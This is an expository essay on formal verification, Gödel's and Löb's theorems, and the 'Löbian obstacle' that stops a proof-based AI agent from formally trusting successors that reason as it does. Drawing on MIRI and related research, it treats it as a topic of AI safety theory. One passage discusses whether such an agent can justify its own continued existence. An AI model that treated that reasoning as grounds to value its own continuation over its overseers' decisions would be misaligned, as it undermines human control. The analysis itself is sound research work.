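# Formal verification of AI systems and the limits that incompleteness theorems set on verifying similar systems

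## Formal verification and the theorems of Gödel and Löb

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a system satisfies a written specification, given stated assumptions about its environment. A proof covers every input the assumptions allow, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. This makes formal verification attractive wherever a single failure would be intolerable, and advanced AI is an obvious candidate. But verification tools are built on mathematical logic, and logicians have known since 1931 that there are limits to what a formal system can prove about itself. These limits become relevant when one reasoning system has to verify another.

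In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of open problems printed in *AI Magazine* in 2015, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) described the long-term problem of verifying systems that "modify, extend, or improve themselves, possibly many times in succession". They wrote that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot apply formal methods "in the obvious way" to gain assurance that "functionally similar formal systems" are accurate. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a system that could do so would be inconsistent. They gave no derivation but cited a technical report by Fallenstein and Soares and a preprint by Weaver, and wrote that it was "not yet clear whether or how this problem can be overcome".

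The scope of that claim is fairly narrow and easy to overstate. Computers verify programs every day, and nothing in Gödel's work prevents this. The derivation, which takes about a page, shows exactly what the claim rules out.

### What a verification theorem looks like

In the general form given by Russell and colleagues, if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. One program small enough to verify by hand divides a by b through repeated subtraction, leaving the quotient in q and the remainder in r.

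```
q = 0
r = a
while r >= b:
    r = r - b
    q = q + 1
```

Let φ be "a and b are whole numbers with a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 1". Let ψ be "the program halts with a = q·b + r and 0 ≤ r < b".

The proof relies on the equation a = q·b + r, which holds at every test of the loop. Before the first test, q is 0 and r is a, so the equation holds trivially. Now suppose that it holds before some test and that r ≥ b, so the program makes another pass. The new remainder is r − b and the new quotient is q + 1, and (q + 1)·b + (r − b) = q·b + r, which is still a. The new remainder is not negative, because r was at least b. By induction on the number of passes, the equation holds at every test. Each pass lowers r by at least 1, and r never drops below 0, so the program halts after at most a passes. It leaves the loop only when r < b. Together, these facts prove ψ for infinitely many inputs without running the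 program.

The theorem's usefulness depends on the choice of φ and ψ. If b = 0, the loop runs forever, and the theorem is still true but no longer applies. If the programmer had required only a = q·b + r and forgotten the condition r < b, a program that sets q to 0 and r to a and then stops would meet the requirement without doing any division. Russell and colleagues borrow an AI version of this mistake from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible dumps its container and cleans up the same dirt again. No proof can certify that a specification captures what people wanted, since there is no separate formal definition of what they wanted to check it against. This is a serious limit on verification, probably the one that causes problems most often, and it does not depend on Gödel's theorems.

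Formal verification works on more than toy programs. Russell and colleagues cite seL4, a complete general-purpose operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and devices), which its developers mathematically checked against a formal specification.

### Theories and their provability predicates

The division proof above is in English, so a person has to judge it. For a computer to check it, the proof has to be written in a theory T, which is a set of axioms and inference rules that let the computer tell mechanically whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* includes this requirement in its definition of such a theory. Checking a proof is then routine, even though finding one may take genius or luck.

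The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has a handful of axioms for successor, addition and multiplication, which on their own make up a weak theory called Robinson arithmetic, or Q. PA adds induction, the principle that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. Induction is infinitely many axioms, one for each property the language can express, but a computer can easily check whether a given sentence is one of them. The division proof used induction on the number of passes, and it can be carried out in PA with some encoding work.

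"T proves P", written T ⊢ P, means that a proof of P from T's axioms exists. T is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Consistency is a minimum requirement, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. T is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, but some consistent theories prove falsehoods. Similarly, a verifier is sound if it never passes a system that violates the specification. A verifier that passes a system only when T proves that the system meets the specification is sound if T is sound.

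Gödel turned questions about proofs into questions about numbers. Every formula gets a code number, and so does every proof, since a proof is a list of formulas. Checking a proof then becomes a computation with numbers. Freund (2023), in *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic*, works through the details of this check. Each line of a coded proof must follow from earlier lines by one of a few rules, and every search in the check has a bound fixed in advance. So there is an arithmetical formula that is true of two numbers exactly when the first codes a proof of the sentence that the second codes. Adding "there is a number p such that" in front of this formula gives the provability predicate Prov, a formula of T that expresses "there is a proof in T of this sentence". Dowek (2023), in *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, uses the notation □P for it.

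Most confusion about Gödel's theorems comes from mixing up statements about a theory T with statements in T's own language. T ⊢ P is a statement about T, made from outside it. □P is a formula in T's language, which T may or may not prove.

If a program halts on a given input with a given output, then T proves that it does, however long the computation. Dowek shows this for any theory that extends Robinson arithmetic (Q), by induction on the structure of the program. For example, when the division program runs on 17 and 5, the pair (q, r) goes from (0, 17) to (1, 12) to (2, 7) to (3, 2), and the program stops because 2 < 5. Every step is a sum or a comparison of particular numbers. Q settles all of these, so the record of the run, suitably written out, is the proof.

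Proof checking is one of these computations. Given a specific proof of P in T, T proves that it is a proof of P, and therefore that P is provable. T also proves P itself, by that same proof.

A program that never halts, however, produces no complete record to turn into a proof, and T may or may not be able to prove in another way that it never halts. The consistency of T is a claim of this kind, because it means that a program searching through all proofs in T for a contradiction will never halt.

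### The two incompleteness theorems

J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 version of the first incompleteness theorem applies to any theory T that is consistent, contains Robinson arithmetic (directly or in translation), and has axioms that a computer can recognise. It states that some sentence in T's language can be neither proved nor refuted in T. Gödel's original version assumed slightly more than consistency.

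Gödel's proof constructs such a sentence, G, for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G. Suppose that T proved G. That proof could be checked within T, so T would also prove □G. But T would also prove ¬□G from G and the equivalence, so T would be inconsistent.

The second theorem concerns the sentence ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. This sentence, usually called Con(T), is T's formal expression of its own consistency. If T is consistent and contains a little more arithmetic than the first theorem needs (PA is more than enough), then T does not prove Con(T). The theorem also requires the provability predicate to be a natural one that satisfies three conditions discussed below. Rosser devised an artificial predicate that, when T is consistent, is true of exactly the same sentences as the natural one, but T does prove the "consistency" statement built from it.

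Each theorem is about provability in one particular system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry stresses. Whatever T leaves open can be proved in some other theory, if only one that takes it as an axiom, so neither theorem shows that some truths are beyond proof altogether. The gaps also lie outside the areas where engineers usually work. ZFC, the usual axiom system for set theory, is more than enough for all ordinary mathematics, which includes proofs that a kernel respects its memory limits or that a controller keeps a valve shut. Some useful theories are too weak for Gödel's theorems to apply. The arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and so is the elementary theory of the real numbers with both operations. For each of these, an algorithm can decide every statement in the theory's language.

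Gaps that concern real programs do exist. A Goodstein sequence starts from any natural number and follows a fixed recipe under which the terms may grow to absurd sizes; Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. So a program that computes the sequence and halts at 0 will halt on every input. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this. PA does prove, for each single starting number, that the program halts there, because each of those runs is a finished computation. Only the general statement escapes it, and Goodstein's own proof, which uses stronger methods, supplies that. A verifier stuck on such a program needs stronger axioms, and mathematicians have them to offer. (The separate result that no single algorithm can decide such questions for all programs at once, undecidability, has consequences of its own.)

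So the incompleteness theorems have almost no effect on everyday verification. They cause trouble when the program being verified is itself a prover and the property to verify is that whatever it proves is true.

### Löb's theorem

The result that makes this precise dates from 1955. Leon Henkin had asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable, in contrast to Gödel's G, which asserts its own unprovability. Martin Löb answered him. The more general theorem now named after Löb came, by Löb's account, from the anonymous referee of his paper, who turned out to be Henkin. Decades later, it became a regular part of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the theory of self-modifying AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced an expository note by Patrick LaVictoire on why so many of the institute's papers cite the theorem.

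The proof needs three facts about the provability predicate, the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions. For all sentences A and B:

- **C1.** If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A.
- **C2.** T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **C3.** T ⊢ □A → □□A.

C1 holds because T can check any given proof of A and so prove that one exists. C2 holds because a proof of A → B and a proof of A combine, with one extra line, into a proof of B, and T has enough induction to establish this for all proofs. C3 states C1 inside T, and it holds because the argument that a proof of A yields a proof of □A is elementary enough for T to carry out. Robinson arithmetic is too weak for the usual proofs of C2 and C3, but PA is strong enough. In *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, Popescu and Traytel formalized both incompleteness theorems in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to see exactly which assumptions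 each version uses. Their proof of the second theorem also relies on these conditions.

The list does not include the implication A → □A, "if A is true then A is provable", which is false for many sentences, including G. C1 is a rule about what T proves, and it does not give T this implication. The list also omits the converse of C1. Dowek points out that a theory can prove □⊥ without proving ⊥. For example, if PA is consistent, then by the second theorem it remains consistent when the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is added, yet the resulting theory proves that a contradiction has a proof.

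The last ingredient is a self-referential sentence. For any formula C(x), there is a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ C(⌜L⌝), where ⌜L⌝ is the code number of L. To construct L, let D(x) be the formula "C holds of the code of the sentence that results from putting the number x into the formula with code x", and let d be the code of D. Putting d into D gives the sentence D(d), which is equivalent to "C holds of the code of D(d)", so D(d) is the required L. A program can print its own source code by the same trick.

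For any sentence P, we can choose C(x) to be "if the sentence with code x is provable, then P". This gives a sentence L, loosely "if this sentence is provable, then P", with T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → P).

**Löb's theorem.** If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

1. T ⊢ L → (□L → P), one half of the equivalence.
2. T ⊢ □(L → (□L → P)), from line 1 by C1.
3. T ⊢ □L → □(□L → P), from line 2 by C2.
4. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □P), from line 3 by C2 again.
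5. T ⊢ □L → □□L, by C3.
6. T ⊢ □L → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ □P → P, the hypothesis of the theorem.
8. T ⊢ □L → P, from lines 6 and 7.
9. T ⊢ L, from line 8 and the other half of the equivalence.
10. T ⊢ □L, from line 9 by C1.
11. T ⊢ P, from lines 8 and 10.

Line 7 introduces the hypothesis, □P → P, and the lines before it hold for any P. The proof has the same structure as an old paradox about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then P". If □ means "it is true that", line 7 holds automatically, and the argument proves every P, including false ones. Provability avoids the paradox only because T does not automatically prove line 7.

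The answer to Henkin's question follows directly from Löb's theorem. If H is a sentence with T ⊢ H ↔ □H, then T ⊢ □H → H, and so T proves H.

The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where P is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥, which is Con(T). So if T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T proves ⊥, and T is inconsistent. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) derives the second theorem this way.

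Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T ⊢ □P → P, and add ¬P to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□P, meaning that T has no proof of P. Since the enlarged theory is inconsistent exactly when T proves P, it proves its own consistency. By the second theorem, it must then be inconsistent, so T proves P.

### Reflection, and what "functionally similar" could mean

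The reflection principle is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, □P → P, taken for every sentence P. It expresses T's soundness in T's own language. It has to be an infinite list of sentences because Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of T's language can define truth for that language, so no single sentence in it can express "everything T proves is true".

Anyone who uses T for verification presumably accepts every instance of □P → P on that list, since they rely on T's proofs. But by Löb's theorem, T proves □P → P exactly when it proves P, so the implication is never needed to derive P. Suppose P is "this program never opens the valve". A verifier would like to accept P on learning that a proof of it exists, without seeing the proof. T justifies this step only if it can prove P anyway.

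*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that little of this depends on arithmetic. Löb's theorem still follows when □ is read as "the agent knows that", as long as that notion of knowledge meets the corresponding conditions. Describing an agent in terms of knowledge instead of proof therefore does not by itself avoid the theorem.

Russell and colleagues do not define the phrase "functionally similar formal systems" in the 2015 claim. In ordinary engineering usage, two systems are functionally similar if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. On that reading the claim would be false, because T can prove that the division program and every copy of it are correct. A prover that works in T can even establish a good deal about an exact copy of its own code, such as that the copy's checker applies the rules of T correctly or that the copy never writes to a certain file.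 But T cannot establish that whatever the copy concludes is true. The original wording also suggests that the claim is about this limit, since it refers to the "accuracy" of a formal system.

Similarity must therefore depend on the theories that the systems reason with. If both use T, Löb's theorem applies directly. Suppose instead that the second system uses a theory T′ at least as strong as T, with all of T's axioms and perhaps more, and let □′P mean "P has a proof in T′". Suppose also that T could prove □′P → P for every P. Every proof in T is also a proof in T′, and T can verify this when the extra axioms are a plain list, so T ⊢ □P → □′P. Together, the two implications give T ⊢ □P → P for every P. By Löb's theorem, T then proves every P, including ⊥, which is the inconsistency that Russell and colleagues warned of. "Functionally similar" therefore makes best sense as "reasoning in the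 same theory or in one at least as strong".

A difference in language does little to help one system prove another consistent. One theory is interpretable in another if some translation turns the theorems of the first into theorems of the second. In that case, if the second theory is consistent, so is the first. PA is about numbers and ZFC without its axiom of infinity is about sets, but they are equivalent in proof strength, and neither can prove the other consistent. Two AI systems with no shared vocabulary could be in the same position.

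A theory can sometimes prove that a weaker theory is sound. For example, ZFC proves PA's consistency and its reflection principle, so a prover that works in ZFC can certify in advance whatever a prover restricted to PA will conclude. But a self-improving system needs this assurance about a theory at least as strong as its own, since the version it builds should reason no worse than it does.

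## Why a reasoner cannot approve a successor that reasons as it does

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff turned this need for assurance into a precise problem about agents. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced their draft paper, describes agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats across generations like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to build such an agent fails because of Löb's theorem, a problem researchers call the Löbian obstacle.

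### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant. Its theory T consists of PA plus a description of the plant, the agent's own hardware and the effects of each action. Each action has a number, and Safe(x) is the formula "carrying out action x causes no accident, now or later". The agent carries out x only after finding a proof of Safe(x) in T. The set-up is idealised because it assumes that the description is complete and correct. If it is, and T is sound, the agent never causes an accident, though it may pass over some safe actions because it hasn't found a proof that they are safe.

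One of the available actions is to build a successor with the same theory and the same rule, and to put it in charge of the plant. This is safe only if everything the successor goes on to do is safe. The parent can read the successor's code, so T proves:

1. For every x, if the successor does x, then □Safe(x).

But the parent's rule requires more than this. Before the parent may build the successor, T has to prove:

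2. For every x, if the successor does x, then Safe(x).

The step that would lead from line 1 to line 2 is:

3. For every x, □Safe(x) → Safe(x).

Line 3 is the reflection principle for sentences of the form "this action is safe". Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at Bristol University, identified the same step in the MIRI interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). The agent knows that its new version will act only after proving that the outcome is good, and wants to conclude that the outcome will actually be good. Fallenstein granted that this inference looks perfectly reasonable. The designers trust proofs in T, or they would have given the agent a different theory, so we would naturally expect the agent to trust those proofs too.

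Suppose T proves line 3. Let action 7 be "open the drain valve while the reactor is hot", which floods the building. Line 3 has an instance for action 7, so T ⊢ □Safe(7) → Safe(7), and by Löb's theorem T ⊢ Safe(7). The same argument works for every action because it uses no facts about valves or reactors. T therefore proves every action safe, and the rule permits both the parent and the successor to do anything. If T describes the plant well enough to prove that action 7 floods the building and so is unsafe, T is also inconsistent.

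The parent can sometimes reach line 2 without line 3 if it knows more about the successor than that it acts on proofs. But a successor may be purely a gatekeeper. When an operator requests action 7, for example, the gatekeeper searches through all the proofs in T and carries out the action if it finds a proof of Safe(7). The gatekeeper does 7 exactly when □Safe(7) is true, and T proves this from the code. So to approve the gatekeeper for this request, T has to prove □Safe(7) → Safe(7), and by Löb's theorem it can do so only if it already proves Safe(7).

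T proves that action 7 would flood the building, so anybody who trusts T expects the gatekeeper to refuse it. But if T is consistent, T cannot prove that the gatekeeper will refuse. A proof of refusal would show that T has no proof of Safe(7). Since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, it would also show that T is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, T can prove its own consistency only if T is inconsistent.

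The obstacle makes an agent with a sound theory reject good successors along with bad ones. This causes no accidents by itself, but it prevents the agent from improving itself in this way. The agent may not even be able to justify staying switched on, because its future self is also a system that will act on proofs nobody has seen yet. If "keep running until tomorrow" counts as an action, T has to prove line 3 before the agent may take it. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* frames the difficulty as the question of why an agent that cannot formally trust its own reasoning should consider its own continued existence valuable. LaVictoire's note for MIRI also goes beyond successors to cover any algorithm that treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about.

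### Why the approval has to be general

If the parent could predict the successor's actions, it could check them one by one and would not need line 3. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, argue that such prediction is impossible in the cases that matter. An agent that could predict in detail what a smarter successor will do would already be as smart as the successor, so the parent has to reason about its successor in abstract terms. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

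Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the standard example. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, they looked at how the machine searched through possible continuations and concluded that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively to that end. Their conclusion was well-founded even though they did not know which moves it would make.

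In the logical model, Arbital's version of this principle is a rule that the parent may mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, such as "for every action x". This rules out "the successor will do 12, and 12 is safe" but allows line 2. If the plant has 20 switches, they have 2²⁰ settings, about a million, and the parent might be able to check them all. But there are 2²⁰⁰ possible plans of ten settings in a row, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, which is too many for any parent to check. Nor can the parent prove them all safe with one general argument, because some of them flood the building. It has to rely on how the successor selects its plans, which brings it back to line 3.

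This applies to more than self-improvement. Slides by Ramana Kumar, a theorem-prover researcher, list both an agent's successors and its peers as more powerful systems it may have to rely on. Kumar (2017) uses formal logic to model the abstract reasoning this requires. Fallenstein and Soares chose proof-based agents for a similar reason. In their view, the Vingean principle is not reflected in expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, which weighs each option by the value and probability of its outcomes.

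### A proof in hand and proofs yet to be found

The parent's trouble is only with proofs that it has not seen. Let Proof(p, P) mean "p is a proof of P in T", where p is a particular text, coded as a number. Then for every particular p and every sentence P,

T ⊢ Proof(p, P) → P.

T proves the implication "if p is a proof of P, then P" whether or not p is a proof of P. If it is, then T proves P, and so also proves that anything implies P. If it is not, T can prove this by running the check, and an implication with a false first half is true. Neither case assumes that T is sound.

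The sentence "for every p, Proof(p, P) → P" is equivalent to □P → P, because □P means that some p is a proof of P. By Löb's theorem, T proves this sentence only if T proves P. So T proves the implication for each particular number p, but in general it cannot prove the sentence that covers all of them. What PA proves about the Goodstein program follows the same pattern.

Suppose that designers leave the parent in control and have the successor send it proposals, each with a proof attached. If the parent checks a proof and it passes, the parent has a proof in T of Safe(x), and its own rule allows it to do x, whether the proof came from a brilliant successor, a hostile one or a lucky guess. However, the parent has to check every proof before anything happens, so the pair can act no faster than the parent can check. Once the parent hands over control, it no longer sees the proofs, and then it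 needs line 3.

T can prove in advance that the pair will never carry out an action without a checked proof. It cannot prove from this that the pair will never carry out an unsafe action, because that claim again covers proofs that do not exist yet. The parent could not approve the arrangement under its own rule, so the designers have to set it up themselves.

Static reasoning about self-modifying programs is hard because the meaning of the language can change while a program runs. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every modification carry a proof, and argues that this makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system. ("Reflection" there means a program's ability to inspect and change itself, not the reflection principle.) Löb's theorem is no obstacle for a modification that has arrived with its proof. But a guarantee about all future modifications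 requires a theory that can establish the soundness of the proofs they will carry, and by Löb's theorem this cannot in general be the theory those proofs are written in.

Accepting any successor that comes with a proof of its safety does not avoid the obstacle either, because that is the parent's original rule. For a successor that acts on proofs in T, the safety proof would have to establish line 2, and that proof is missing.

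### Stronger theories and the loss of strength

The obvious repair is to add line 3 to the agent's theory T as an axiom, since the agent's builders already believe it. The result depends on which theory the □ refers to. If it means provability in the enlarged theory, Löb's theorem applies and the enlarged theory proves every action safe. If it means provability in the original T, the axiom is true as long as T is sound, and this problem does not arise. But the enlarged theory then proves that T can be trusted on safety without proving the same of itself.

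Repeating this step gives a sequence of theories. Let T₀ be the original theory. T₁ is T₀ plus the reflection principle for T₀, T₂ is T₁ plus the reflection principle for T₁, and so on. Each principle must have the general form of line 3, with "for every x" inside the sentence, so that one axiom covers all actions. If T₀ is sound, so is every theory in the sequence.

An agent that starts with T₅ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₄, because T₅ proves that whatever T₄ proves safe is safe. This also covers the successor's own decision to build something, since the successor will need a proof in T₄ that building it is safe. The T₄ agent can approve a T₃ agent, and so on down to T₀, which makes five approved generations, each with a weaker theory than the one before. The T₀ agent cannot approve another T₀ agent, only an agent with a still weaker theory.

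The Goodstein program shows how a successor can lose the ability to prove that a plan is safe. Suppose that T₀ is PA and that a plan is safe only if the program halts on every input. PA cannot prove that the program always halts, but it can prove that, for every starting number, there is a PA proof that the program halts. T₁ includes the reflection principle for PA, so T₁ can prove that the program always halts. A T₁ agent can therefore adopt the plan, but the T₀ agent it builds cannot.

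Fallenstein spoke of an AI that goes through billions of rewrites, and designers could allow for this by starting ten billion levels up. The theory at that level still has axioms that a computer can recognise, and the strength lost in any one step would not affect proofs about valves. A successor may also be faster and better informed than its parent while reasoning in a weaker theory. But the designers have to fix the number of generations in advance, and the last and presumably most capable agent gets the weakest theory. Starting infinitely high does not help either. A theory that contains every Tₙ proves the reflection principle for each of them, but its agent has to give its successor some particular Tₙ, and that n limits the number of later generations.

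The ladder fails for two peers that need to trust each other, because at most one of two agents on a ladder can trust the other. Suppose that A's theory proves the reflection principle for B's theory, and vice versa. Then B's theory proves that A's theory is consistent. Because that proof can be checked mechanically, A's theory proves "B's theory proves that A's theory is consistent", and the reflection principle for B then lets it prove that A's theory is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, A's theory is therefore inconsistent, and the same argument shows that B's is too. Researchers have since found constructions that avoid the loss of strength, each with some other drawback.

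### Copies, imitation and trust from outside

The parent cannot avoid the obstacle by copying its own code unchanged, though newcomers often suggest this. T can prove that the copy is as safe as the parent. But to conclude that the copy is safe, the parent also needs line 3 applied to itself, that is, a proof that it is safe on inputs it has not yet seen and with proofs it has not yet found.

A more promising approach is for the parent to require that the successor act only where the parent would have acted if it had seen the same proof. Requiring the successor to do only what the parent would actually do would defeat the purpose of building a more capable successor, which is to find proofs the parent would have missed. Line 1 expresses the weaker requirement, and T proves line 1. The designers could therefore add an exception to the rule, so that ordinary actions need a proof of safety but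 building a successor needs only evidence that the successor follows the same rule.

Whether this works depends on what the parent accepts as evidence. Suppose it accepts any proof in T that the successor follows the rule. The successor will then build a grandchild based on a similar proof, which the parent has not seen. To be sure that the grandchild follows the rule, the parent must infer this from the existence of a proof in T, so the same obstacle arises one generation later.

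Suppose instead that the parent only checks that the successor's rule-enforcing code matches its own character by character. Then T can prove, by induction on the generations, that no descendant ever takes an ordinary action without a proof in T. A human who believes that T is sound can conclude that the whole line is safe. This seems the best of the simple repairs, but it permanently freezes the theory and the rule-enforcing code, including any flaws in them. The agent also no longer uses its own judgement of what is safe to decide on successors, and only the human takes the final step from "provably safe" to "safe".

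*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, addresses that final step. It starts from the premise that formulas get their meaning from a semantics, a mapping from formulas to things in the agent's surroundings, so whether provable formulas are true depends on that mapping. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling can apply its logic correctly and still reach false conclusions about the game. No logic can rule this out using only its own rules, so any reasoner, including a human, has to hold the soundness of its logic as a belief outside the logic and revise that belief when experience contradicts it. The post concludes that an agent with such a belief about its logic L will accept proofs in L from any source, and that this removes the obstacle.

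A critic in the discussion below the post compared reinterpreting the theorem to trying to "solve the Lobstacle by forgetting Lob's theorem", and kept asking what the agent would then do differently. If the agent's belief that L is sound plays no part in its decisions, it still follows the old rule and rejects the same successors. If the belief does play a part, the agent is in effect using a stronger logic L′, which is L plus "L is sound". It can then trust successors that use L, but not successors that share its belief about L. The post warns that writing the belief into L′ as an axiom would make L′ inconsistent, but the critic pointed out that this happens only if the axiom asserts the soundness of L′ itself.

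The critic is right about the logic. L′ is T₁ on the ladder, and the post proposes a single step down it. A reply defended the post by arguing that A needs B only to produce proofs in L, whatever else B may believe. This is true, but the proposal still fails. If A reads the proofs, it needs no belief about soundness. If A does not read them, it can trust B, but B, with nothing beyond L, cannot approve another agent like itself. The post is right that the designers stand outside T and may have good grounds for believing that T is sound and that its description of the plant is accurate, so the obstacle does not stop them from approving the successor.

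### Whether real systems would run into it

The derivation assumes agents that search through proofs of any length, but real agents have to limit their search. A successor that considers only proofs of up to 1,000 characters, in an alphabet of 50 symbols, has about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ candidates. For any fixed limit like this, T does prove "if there is a proof of P within the limit, then P", because the candidates can be checked one by one within T. If one of them proves P, then T proves P, and if none does, T proves that there is no such proof within the limit. But that argument is too long for anyone to write out, and the parent needs one short enough to find.

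Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed. It concerns a series of sentences, each with its own limit on proof length, where the limits grow fast enough. Roughly, if T shows, in a single proof covering the whole series, that each sentence is true if it has a proof within its limit, then T proves every sentence from some point on. So capping proof length does not by itself remove the obstacle.

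Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* would do without infinity. It cites an estimate that the universe can hold no more than 10¹²⁰ bits of information, and proposes a consistent and complete logical theory for the agents in it. By the first incompleteness theorem, such a theory cannot contain Robinson arithmetic, so the usual proof of Löb's theorem does not apply. But "complete" may mean only that a search through an enormous number of cases would settle every question, and an agent inside the universe cannot carry out such a search. The agent would still need short general arguments about its successors, and Critch's result suggests that the difficulty could return in those arguments.

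The more serious objection is that no realistic AI will prove its actions safe. MIRI's researchers agreed. The abstract that MIRI published for *Vingean Reflection* says real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defends the model as the best available formal account of abstract reasoning. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, circulated a summary of MIRI's position in which practical robust reasoners would be "meaningfully analogous" to logical ones and would meet the same obstructions. A reply from MIRI's side rejected even that, saying that the systems its researchers had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than human beings do.

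Fallenstein thought the obstacle was unlikely to disappear by itself once agents used probabilities, and gave MIRI two reasons. Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results about self-reference that includes Tarski's theorem on truth and Turing's on halting programs, and similar arguments defeat simple-minded forms of probabilistic reasoning.

The second reason was that if an AI rewrites itself a billion times and should keep its goals with 99% probability, each rewrite can carry a risk of only about one in 100 billion. Luke Muehlhauser, the interviewer, asked Fallenstein about a suggestion from Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, to use martingales. These are a statistical tool that can bound the total risk over a long run even when each step involves chance. Fallenstein accepted that this allows somewhat larger risks at some steps, but most steps would still need extreme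 confidence. Experiments cannot provide that confidence, because nobody can simulate how a rewrite made today will turn out once the system is far more powerful. Formally checked proofs were the only method Fallenstein knew of that could provide it.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on a long series of rewrites in which nobody can notice a bad one and undo it. If people can inspect and reverse each step, the tolerable risk per step is far higher, and ordinary testing is more useful. Fallenstein also expected a future AI to prove theorems about all of its own component parts. Muehlhauser objected that formal verification scales badly, both in the computation it needs and in the labour of writing specifications. Fallenstein answered that an AI built from scratch could have mathematical intuitions that translate easily into formal proofs. The leading AI systems since then have been trained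 neural networks, which nobody designed to reason in that way.

Muehlhauser also asked about people who feel they could change themselves many times and keep their goals without proving anything. Fallenstein thought they underestimate the problem, because the changes people make to themselves don't alter the brain's basic design and are small even compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee. A self-improving AI would probably change its design much more deeply. This weakens the comparison with humans, but it does not show that an AI would need proofs to do better.

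Even sympathetic researchers disagreed about how important the problem was. According to Arbital's page on stable self-improvement, the problem raises open philosophical questions, but it is doubtful that they deserve a central place in AI safety. Kumar took a middle position, arguing in his slides that proofs about AI systems in general are premature because nobody yet has clear specifications for them, but that reflective reasoning is the one area where formal methods could already be useful.

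More recent work has largely moved away from agents that must prove their actions safe. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats the Löbian obstacle as part of the field's history. It credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but adds that he did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. The paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

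## What a system can prove about its own consistency

The parent agent at the chemical plant cannot build its successor because T does not prove, for every action x, that □Safe(x) implies Safe(x). For many specifications it would be enough if T could prove its own consistency. Suppose that T describes the plant as a computation that runs step by step, and that Safe(x) means "after action x, no step is an accident". If T proved Safe(x) and an accident nevertheless followed at step 900, T would also prove that step 900 is an accident, because the first 900 steps are a finished computation. T would then be inconsistent. T can carry out this argument itself, so for every x,

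T ⊢ Con(T) → (□Safe(x) → Safe(x)).

Logicians call a sentence Π₁ if it states that some mechanical check succeeds for every number, as Safe(x) does here. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) uses the general fact that, for Π₁ sentences, T's reflection principle is equivalent to T's consistency.

T does not prove Con(T), by the second incompleteness theorem. But a theory can prove some weaker or altered statements of its own consistency. Dan Willard weakened the theory, Sergei Artemov changed what counts as a proof of consistency, and Pavel Pudlák studied the claim that no short proof leads to a contradiction. Any of these would help the parent if it yielded □Safe(x) → Safe(x).

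### Willard's self-verifying theories

Willard spent decades studying theories of arithmetic that prove their own consistency. In *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, Willard (2018) calls a theory self-justifying if it is consistent and one of its axioms or theorems states that it is.

The self-reference trick behind Löb's theorem makes it easy to write the axiom "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this one", which states the consistency of the theory that includes it. Stephen Kleene discussed such axioms, and he and later logicians warned that adding one can make a theory inconsistent. For example, PA with this axiom added would prove its own consistency, and because the extended theory contains PA, it would be inconsistent by the second incompleteness theorem. It is harder to weaken the other axioms enough to avoid this while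 keeping the theory useful.

Willard constructed theories that prove their own consistency by restricting how fast numbers can grow. Their language has symbols for subtraction and division but none for multiplication, and it treats x·y = z as a relation between three numbers. The theories can settle particular cases such as 6·7 = 42, but they do not prove that multiplication is total, meaning that for every x and y there is a z with x·y = z. Robinson arithmetic does prove this, so Willard's theories do not contain Robinson arithmetic, and the usual form of Gödel's theorem does not apply to them.

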